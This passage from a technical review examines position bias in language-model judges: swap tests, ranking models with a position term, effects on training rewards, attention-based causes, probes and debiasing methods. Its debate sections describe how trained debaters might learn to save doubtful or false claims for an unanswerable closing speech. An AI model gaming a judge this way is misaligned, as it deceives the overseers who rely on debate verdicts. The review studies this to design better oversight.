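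The rule also treats a judge that calls two answers equal in both orders the same as one that picks the first answer both times. Only the judge that calls them equal is consistent. The other changes its preference when the order changes, which is poor evidence that the answers are close. Zarei and colleagues compared the pairs of summaries on which judges flipped with those on which they were consistent. The average similarity was 0.876 for the flipped pairs and 0.868 for the consistent ones, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Similarly worded summaries can still differ in quality, but the flipped pairs were not an obviously separate group of near-duplicates.

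Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped can discard most of the data. Zarei and colleagues kept a set of three summaries of the same article only if the judge named the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. With the worst combinations of judge and prompt layout, between 117 and 161 of the 800 sets remained. In the news-summary comparisons by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5's answer stayed the same after the swap on at most 92 of 1,000 pairs.

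The verdicts that survive the filter are consistent with one another. In Zarei's stable sets, at most 1.7% of three-summary comparisons were circular, with the judge preferring the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Choosing winners at random would make a quarter of them circular. But so few verdicts survive that a ranking built on them may rest on a small and unusual part of the test.

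### Ranking models with a position term

A developer who wants to rank systems can keep every verdict and estimate the bias along with the rankings. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a score and predicts the log-odds of a win from the difference between two scores. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver extended it to allow for order within a pair. In the version that Cai and colleagues use in *DIAL*, the log-odds that judge *k* prefers competitor *i*, shown first, to competitor *j* are

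*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b*ₖ

where the *s* terms are that judge's scores for the two competitors and *b*ₖ is its position bias.

It may seem that a developer who has already balanced the order doesn't need the extra term. In *OSCAR*, Liu and colleagues show why balance isn't quite enough. With both orders equally common, the chance that the judge prefers the better answer is

½[σ(*d* + *b*) + σ(*d* − *b*)]

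where σ turns log-odds into a probability. When the answers are equally good, this is exactly one half, so the preference for a slot has gone. But as *d* increases, the averaged probability rises more slowly than it would without the bias. For nearly equal answers, the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality shrinks by a factor of

1 − *D*²

where *D* is the first slot's share of picks minus the second's when the answers are equally good.

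In the worked example, *D* is about 0.64, so the apparent sensitivity to small differences is 60% of the true value. Zhang and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5's bias on news summaries at 2.35 in log-odds, which by the formula reduces apparent sensitivity to about 32% of the true value. A bias of 4 would reduce it to 7%.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on real judges. They estimated each judge's bias from 594 questions, then used another 198 to measure its sensitivity with and without a position term. Across the 15 judges where they could make the comparison, actual and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging each pair over both orders did not eliminate the shrinkage. The typical judge kept 93% of its adjusted sensitivity, but gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout 54%.

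If one judge compares every system with every other equally often and in both orders, this shrinkage compresses the gaps in the ranking but doesn't change the order of the systems. Real leaderboards rarely meet these conditions. Different judges shrink the gaps by different amounts, so a developer who gives more weight to sensitive judges, or drops insensitive ones, may be unknowingly penalizing judges for position bias. On one dataset, adding the position term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges.

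Including the position term can also change which system ranks first. On MT-Bench, a model without the term ranked Claude-v1 first, while the model with it ranked GPT-4 first. The ranking with the term matched the one from 1,689 human votes. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test covered only six systems and only the top two swapped places. Stronger evidence is that the term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14–23% on all four datasets.

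Cai and colleagues point out another problem with averaging verdicts across the two orders. Suppose system X is better than Y by 0.85 in log-odds, and Y is better than Z by the same amount, so X is better than Z by 1.7. With a position bias of 1.5, averaging shrinks the smaller gaps to 0.52 each and the larger gap to 1.13. The two smaller gaps now add up to only 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three results, even though one fits the judge's underlying preferences perfectly.

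Balancing the order still helps a great deal. Liu and colleagues prove that when a ranking model does not account for a small position bias, the error in its scores is roughly proportional to the bias if the order is unbalanced, but to the square of the bias if it is balanced. With balanced order, halving the bias therefore cuts the error to about a quarter. The balance has to hold for each judge and each pair of systems, because a system can appear first and second equally often overall and still always come first against its strongest rival.

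The position term is most useful when the order is badly unbalanced. Cai and colleagues swapped the order in only 5% of the comparisons made by five order-sensitive judges, leaving the rest in one order. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, and worse still when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose purely by position. The models with a position term remained stable on all three benchmarks.

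However, such a model corrects a ranking without correcting the individual verdicts behind it. It can estimate that a judge favours the first slot by 1.5, but it doesn't show which of that judge's verdicts were wrong. It also can't recover a preference that the judge never expressed, as with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

### Training on the judge's verdicts

In training, each verdict becomes a reward, so it is partly true that only the average matters. If a model's answers appear in each slot equally often, the model can't get a higher reward by imitating the answers that usually appear in the favoured slot, and better answers still get higher rewards on average. The errors caused by order should cancel out over enough training, but the judge's bias means that more training is needed.

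Suppose a trainer wants to detect a small improvement in answers as good as those in the worked example. If each pair is judged in one random order and the trainer ignores which order it was, this takes about 2.1 times as many verdicts as with an unbiased judge. Judging each pair in both orders reduces this to about 1.4 times, counting each order as a separate verdict. These figures assume that all the pairs are equally hard. Saving verdicts is a better reason to judge both orders than average accuracy, which is the same with one random order.

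Random order can do more damage when the trainer compares two rewards directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on pairs of speeches defending the same side of the same debate. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate, and training pushed the model towards the speech with the higher reward. The judge saw the debaters in random order.

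Imagine two such speeches for the correct side, one of which raises the pull from 0.85 to 1.05. These are the judge's probabilities for that side:

| Speech | Its side comes first | Its side comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Better speech | 93% | 39% |
| Weaker speech | 91% | 34% |

The better speech gets a higher reward than the weaker one when both are judged in the same order, whichever order that is. But if the order is randomized separately for each speech, a quarter of the time the better speech gets 39% and the weaker one gets 91%. In those cases, training pushes the model strongly toward the weaker speech. Using the same order for both speeches avoids this and takes no extra work. Averaging each speech's reward over both orders also works.

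Arnesen and colleagues' results suggest that randomizing the order can be good enough in practice. After training, judges were about 4 percentage points more accurate on debates between copies of the trained model. The researchers had also fine-tuned their judge to give better-calibrated probabilities, which may have helped. They didn't compare ways of handling order, so accuracy might have improved more, or sooner, if each debate had been judged in both orders.

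When a trainer or user takes only the top answer from a group, there may be no later comparison to cancel an error. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order within a scoring rubric, not the order of two answers, and found that reordering changed which candidate came top in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least overall bias. The study recommends random shuffling if the only aim is a better correlation between scores, but a judge's scores can correlate well over many answers even if it quite often chooses the wrong one.

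Reporting a judge's accuracy in each order would at least let trainers see the order effect. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports accuracy in the original order, in the reverse order and on average for judges that compare images. It warns that a judge that does well in only one order produces a reward "entangled with input ordering rather than genuine quality". An average of 63% could come from a judge that scores 63% in both orders or from one that scores 91% in one order and 34% in the other, and these would be very different to train against. Trainers can also reward the judge for giving the same verdict in both orders, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes.

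### When a debater knows its position

Randomizing the order with a coin toss stops competitors from adapting to their position only if they write before they learn the result. This is easy to arrange for two finished answers, but debaters may know their speaking positions from the start.

In Kenton's 2024 debates, the order of the answers was random, but the debater named Alice always defended the first answer, and its arguments always came first in the transcript. A model trained in this format could learn from its name alone whether the judge would read it first or second, and write accordingly. Khan and colleagues removed one clue about the order the judge would see by showing each debater a transcript with its own arguments at the top.

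A sequential debate can't hide the speaking order, because the second speaker replies to the first. Carro and colleagues (2025) alternated which side opened, but each debate still had a last speaker who could make claims that nobody would answer.

In debate, the favoured position is also least likely to help right and wrong answers equally. A debater with a false claim gains more from speaking last than an honest one, because a reply might have refuted the false claim, while the honest debater's best claims would probably have survived. Suppose speaking last adds 0.5 to the correct side's log-odds and 1.5 to the wrong side's, with the pull still at 0.85. The judge is then right 79% of the time when the correct side speaks last and 34% when it speaks first, or 57% on average. Averaging the log-odds gives 59%, rather than the 70% expected with no order effect, because the two advantages no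 longer cancel.

Training could make this worse. If a coin toss decides who opens, a debater practises speaking last in half its debates and can learn a separate strategy for those debates. In the lake debate, the cold-air side might learn to save its claim about autumn wind for the closing speech, and the density side would also learn to hold back claims when it spoke last. Two copies of the same model would still each win half the debates, so a researcher who checked only whether the format was fair to both debaters would see nothing wrong, even as the closing speeches became less reliable.

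It isn't known how readily debaters would learn to save claims for the final speech. Neither Carro's nor Kenton's 2024 experiments trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Carro's debaters also received the same instructions in every later round, and these didn't identify the final speech, so deliberate saving is unlikely to explain the second speaker's success there. Ending each debate at an unpredictable point might discourage the tactic, since a debater who held back a claim would risk never making it, but none of these experiments tried that.

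When debaters speak simultaneously, each side can save a doubtful claim for its final speech, which the other side can't answer. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters could each have learned to do this. Randomizing the order in which the judge reads the speeches would make this tactic equally useful to both sides, but it wouldn't let either side reply.

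## Causes inside the model and changes to the judge

Balancing the order leaves the judge as biased as before. A developer could instead try to change the judge, which is easier if they have some idea where in the language model the bias comes from.

### How masked attention favours early text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of the network, a step called attention updates every token's representation with information from other tokens. Most language models use a causal mask, which limits this information to the token itself and the tokens before it. When a judge reads two answers, therefore, only the second answer's representations can include information from the other answer.

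*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that stacking many masked layers gives early text more influence, because that text can reach the verdict by more routes. From the second layer on, the verdict draws on the first answer both directly and through the second answer, whose representation already contains part of the first.

A toy version shows the effect. Treat the question, the two answers and the verdict as four single tokens, and let each token spread its attention equally over itself and everything before it. This is how much of the information at the verdict comes from each source:

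| Layers | Question | First answer | Second answer | Verdict's own token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

After one layer, the two answers count equally. After three, the first counts about three times as much as the second.

Wu and colleagues prove that, as long as the network's weights stay bounded, the share of the very first token approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text says. The share of the token in place *j* is at most a constant times

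(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)*ᵗ*

where *t* is the number of layers and ε is a small positive number, so this limit shrinks faster for later tokens. The result depends on attention never giving an earlier token a weight of exactly zero. Letting tokens see only a window of recent text slows the process but doesn't stop it.

The first token in a judging prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so the theorem implies that both answers eventually lose influence, and the second probably loses it sooner.

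### How position encodings pull the other way

Models also need a position encoding, which gives attention information about where tokens are. Some encodings weaken the influence of distant text. The simplest, a decay mask, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount *m* for every place it lies further back. Wu and colleagues show that after *t* layers, the influence of a token *x* places back is roughly proportional to

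C(*t* + *x*, *x*) × e^(−*mx*)

The first factor, the number of routes from that token, grows with distance, while the second, the decay, shrinks. Their product is largest at about *x* = *t*/(e^*m* − 1).

With *m* = 0.1, the peak is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 380 after 40. If both answers are 200 tokens long and the verdict follows immediately, the peak falls in the second answer with 10 layers and in the first with 40. Rotary encoding, the most popular kind, has a similar but gentler effect under Wu's simplifying assumptions.

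To test the theory, the researchers trained small networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a query, with the match equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks favoured early items more under every encoding. Both encodings shifted some of the preference towards later items, and the decay mask did so more strongly. These networks had one attention unit per layer and lacked many components of a full language model, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

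### What the architecture doesn't explain

Wu's theory is about how much each answer influences the judge. Extra influence alone doesn't explain why the first answer would win more often, because a judge that takes in more of that answer should notice its mistakes as well as its merits.

It also doesn't explain judges that favour the second answer. A peak in influence at some distance could perhaps explain why DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first summary when the summaries came last in the prompt and the second when a long article followed them. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary even when the summaries came last.

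The number of layers in a model may account for some differences in position bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, tested judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters picked the better answer 30% of the time when it came first and 77% when it came second. The 110-billion version had the opposite bias, picking the better answer 87% of the time when it came first and 76% when it came second. Larger models usually have more layers, but they also differ in ability.

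Training can reverse the direction of a judge's position bias without changing its architecture. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On one set of human preferences, the original was right 90% of the time when the better answer came first and 65% when it came second. The retrained version scored 61% and 72%. The reversal did not appear on a second set, where both versions slightly favoured the first answer.

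Wu's small networks also picked up biases from their training data. When the matching item was always first or last in training, networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and neglect the middle. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models searching for information favoured early text less as the input filled more of the context window, while their preference for text near the end stayed about the same.

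The attention mask and the position encoding don't explain a preference for the letter A, because they depend on where a token is, not which letter it is. The preference likely arises because the judge gives its verdict as a token, and it has learned from its training text how probable "A" and "B" are in different contexts. If it starts out leaning towards "A", the answer with that label needs less merit to win. Further training could strengthen or weaken this preference, but there is little direct evidence on how it does so in judges.

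### Finding the bias in a judge's activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and a probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from them. *Will the Judge Flip?* used probes to predict, from a single reading, whether swapping the order of the answers would change the verdict. The researchers recorded activations just before the judge named a winner, then scored each probe by how often it rated a pair that flipped as more likely to flip than one that didn't, a measure on which guessing would score 50%.

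The probes scored from 62% for Llama-3.1-8B to 85% for Qwen3-8B. Predictions based on the judge's first choice, its stated confidence, the probabilities of its possible verdicts and the lengths of the answers scored 51% and 78% for the same two judges. Without retraining, the probes scored 69–85% on MT-Bench. A developer could use a probe to decide which pairs to judge twice, though the study didn't measure how many calls this would save.

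A successful prediction doesn't identify a cause, since the probe may only detect that a pair is difficult. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) switched off attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, in 41 judges while they were running. Disabling the few heads with the most effect on position bias reduced it by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others.

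A small, identifiable set of attention heads therefore carries a good deal of the bias, but much of it remains when those heads are turned off. Finding the right heads also requires intervening on the model. A common shortcut, adding up each component's direct contribution to the verdict, often picked the wrong components because 82% of the biased effect passed through other parts of the network first.

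### Processing both answers symmetrically

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the asymmetry with PINE, a method that needs no training. It lets tokens in each answer draw on the other answer, but keeps the usual mask within each answer so that word order still matters. PINE also reassigns the answers' positions. For tokens inside an answer, that answer is placed last, and for tokens outside both answers, the answer with the stronger attention score is placed closer. Because these scores are computed without using position, the output is provably the same whichever answer comes first.

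The proof covers moving a whole answer together with its label. If the label is part of the answer's block, giving the answer a different letter changes the input, so a label preference can still affect the verdict.

The paper reports gains of mostly 8 to 10 percentage points on reasoning questions, compared with a random order. But some of its random-order baselines look too low:

| Judge, reasoning questions | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Random order, as reported | PINE |
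|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

A random order should give a score close to the average of the two fixed orders, but three of these judges scored lower with it than with either fixed order. Across the nine models tested, PINE's mean gain on reasoning is 7.1 points over the random order but 3.6 over the average of the fixed orders. On all of RewardBench, the gain falls from 1.7 points to 0.8 when measured against that average. Qwen 1.5 72B did worse with PINE than its fixed-order average, and on the full benchmark it also scored a point below its random-order result.

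PINE takes about twice as long as an ordinary judgment, so it saves no time over judging both orders, and it requires access to the model's internals. In the two small models where both methods were tested, PINE beat averaging over both orders by 4 to 5 points on reasoning but by less than 1 point overall.

### Training on both orders and scoring answers alone

With training, the extra work happens before the judge is in use. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges on 22,000 pairs in which they had deliberately made one answer worse. Some judges saw each pair in one random order, and others saw both orders. A third version earned its reward only if it picked the better answer in both orders. Requiring the right answer matters because a judge rewarded only for consistency could learn to pick the shorter answer every time.

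They also trained a judge that scores each answer alone from 0 to 10. This judge can't have a position bias, but it can give both answers the same score. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions on questions with a correct answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, counting a tie as half right.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flip or tie | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
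|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 44% | 26% | 54% |
| Trained on one order | 38% | 37% | 25% | 58% |
| Trained on both orders | 39% | 37% | 24% | 59% |
| Rewarded for both orders | 44% | 29% | 27% | 58% |
| Scores each answer alone | 54% | 9% | 37% | 59% |

Adding swapped copies to the training data hardly affected flips on this test, although it reduced them from 33% to 28% on JudgeBench. Rewarding the judge for being right in both orders worked better. Scoring each answer separately produced by far the most consistent verdicts.

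Yet average accuracy on this test was nearly the same for all four trained judges. The judge that scored each answer separately was right in both orders more often than the others, but it was also wrong in both orders more often. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is better because they count a judge as correct only when it is right in both orders. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, the separate-scoring judge led by about 3 points in average accuracy.

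Separate scoring also removes the comparison between answers, which can help a capable judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o was right on up to 90.5% of RewardBench when it chose between two answers and 88.0% when it scored them separately. Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scoring, at 79% against 74%.

### Consistent but wrong

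A judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass every swap test. Mukherjee and Sitaram show that removing position bias from a judge with a preference like this can make it less accurate.

Fifty judges were tested on LLMBar, a benchmark whose hard questions pair a good answer with a worse one that looks better. With a single reading of each pair, the judges were right 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowered their accuracy to 45.6%, because position bias had partly hidden their preference for longer answers.

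The log-odds model explains how this happens. Position bias moves a judge's accuracy closer to 50%, whether it would otherwise be above or below that. In the earlier example of a judge with a pull of 0.85, removing the bias raised accuracy from 63% to 70%. If the pull were −0.85, so that the judge tended to prefer the wrong answer, removing the same bias would lower accuracy from 37% to 30%.

Averaging over both orders improved accuracy on the other seven benchmarks Mukherjee and Sitaram used, sometimes by more than 10 points. Consistency therefore usually helps, but only because most judges lean towards the better answer on most questions. Cai and colleagues likewise treat removing position effects and matching human preferences as separate problems, and use some human verdicts to solve the second.

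A judge can give the wrong verdict even when its activations contain useful information about which answer is better. A probe trained on the activations of the same 50 judges picked the better answer on 84.6% of the hard LLMBar questions. Much of that accuracy came from surface features such as length, but the probe still scored 68.6% with the influence of the measured surface features removed. On JudgeBench, the probe did no better than averaging the verdicts over both orders.

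### Reading probabilities instead of a single word

A judge's verdict for the first answer doesn't show whether the judge gave that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two ways of combining verdicts from both orders. One takes the judge's chosen answer in each order and declares a tie if the two conflict. The other averages the probabilities from both orders, then picks a winner.

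When the judge could answer first, second or tie, averaging the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench from 57% to 73%. Averaging changes the result only when the verdicts from the two orders conflict, so the whole gain came from those pairs. The judge's probabilities on them still contained some useful information about which answer was better, even though position had overridden it in the verdicts. GPT-4o, tested without the tie option, gained less than a point because fewer of its verdicts conflicted.

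Probabilities also help when a judge scores each answer separately. Llama's most likely score was the same for both answers on 35% of pairs. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, broke most of these ties and raised its accuracy from 72% to 79%.

This method recovers information without changing the judge, so a comparison still needs both orders. It adds little computation to judging both orders, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't let users see.

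### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before choosing might help it find real differences between the answers, but it might also lead the judge to settle on an answer early and then justify that choice.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found signs of the second effect. When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before choosing, the spread of its verdict probabilities almost vanished, and severe position bias became more common. Once a model has written that one answer is better, its verdict is almost certain, so the verdict's probability no longer reflects any earlier doubt. Explanations still raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 69% to 74% when it chose between two answers, but lowered it from 79% to 73% when it scored answers separately.

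*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in small models choosing between economic options. Reasoning made the estimated position bias about 3 times as large in Gemma 2, 4 times in Ministral 3 and 15 times in Llama 3.1, and reversed its direction in Qwen 3. Reasoning generally made choices more deterministic, which could enlarge an existing bias but wouldn't reverse it.

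Models trained to reason at length look better. The study by Wang, Lou and colleagues lists a preference for later answers as a finding about reasoning models, but its own results show that DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, had a much stronger one than DeepSeek-R1. These are their accuracies on four sets of human preferences:

| Set | V3, better answer first | V3, better answer second | R1, better answer first | R1, better answer second |
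|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerton | 39% | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| Orca | 59% | 91% | 71% | 82% |
| Py | 61% | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Truthy | 59% | 79% | 73% | 78% |

R1's gap between the two orders was less than half of V3's on every set, and its average accuracy was slightly higher. This agrees with the SAGE results, where R1 changed fewer verdicts than V3 on hard pairs. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions when they had to find an answer among several documents.

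However, training models to reason may introduce a weakness of its own. Inserting a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made reasoning models favour the later one. Wang, Lou and colleagues attribute this to training that favours text resembling reasoning. In a reasoning model's own writing, such a phrase often comes before a correction, so the model may treat the second option as an improved version of the first.

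More reasoning doesn't always reduce bias either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary models from four families on a range of cognitive biases, and found that the reasoning model was not less biased in any family. Reasoning probably reduces position bias most when it lets the judge check something, such as a calculation or a quotation. A short explanation from a small model may only state the model's initial preference.

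### Changes that could reduce a last-word advantage

These experiments used finished answers, so they don't show what would happen in a debate where speakers reply to each other. The closing speaker in a debate benefits from having seen the opponent's arguments, from making claims the opponent can't answer, and from recency. Most of these changes to the judge could affect only recency.

PINE could treat the two speeches in a simultaneous round symmetrically. In a sequential debate, it would hide which speech was a reply to which, and the judge needs to know the order to recognise that nobody had a chance to answer the closing claim. Switching off the heads that carry position bias might reduce recency bias without hiding the order, but those heads might also help the judge follow the argument.

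If one speech answers another, the judge can't be trained on copies with the order swapped. A trainer could instead rerun each debate with the other side closing and reward the judge for being right both times. The trainer shouldn't reward the judge merely for naming the same winner, because the new arguments may justify a different verdict. Scoring each side alone would keep either side from having the last word, but the judge could no longer weigh each side's rebuttals against the claims they attack.

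Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts is more promising. If closing speakers often win with false claims that their opponents have no chance to answer, a judge trained on debates with known answers would get more reward by discounting such claims. It could still give full weight to closing points it can check itself. Training would need to include debaters who have learned to save doubtful claims for the end, since a judge trained only on honest closing speeches would learn to trust whatever is said last.

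A judge's probabilities could help find the debates most at risk from the advantage of speaking last. If the judge gives one side a 30% chance before the closing speech and 80% after it, the verdict depends on material that the opponent never answered. The judge could then list the new claims in that speech, say which it can verify, and ask the opponent for a short reply to the rest. This directly addresses the unanswered claims, but it works only if the judge can recognise which claims are new and which it can check.
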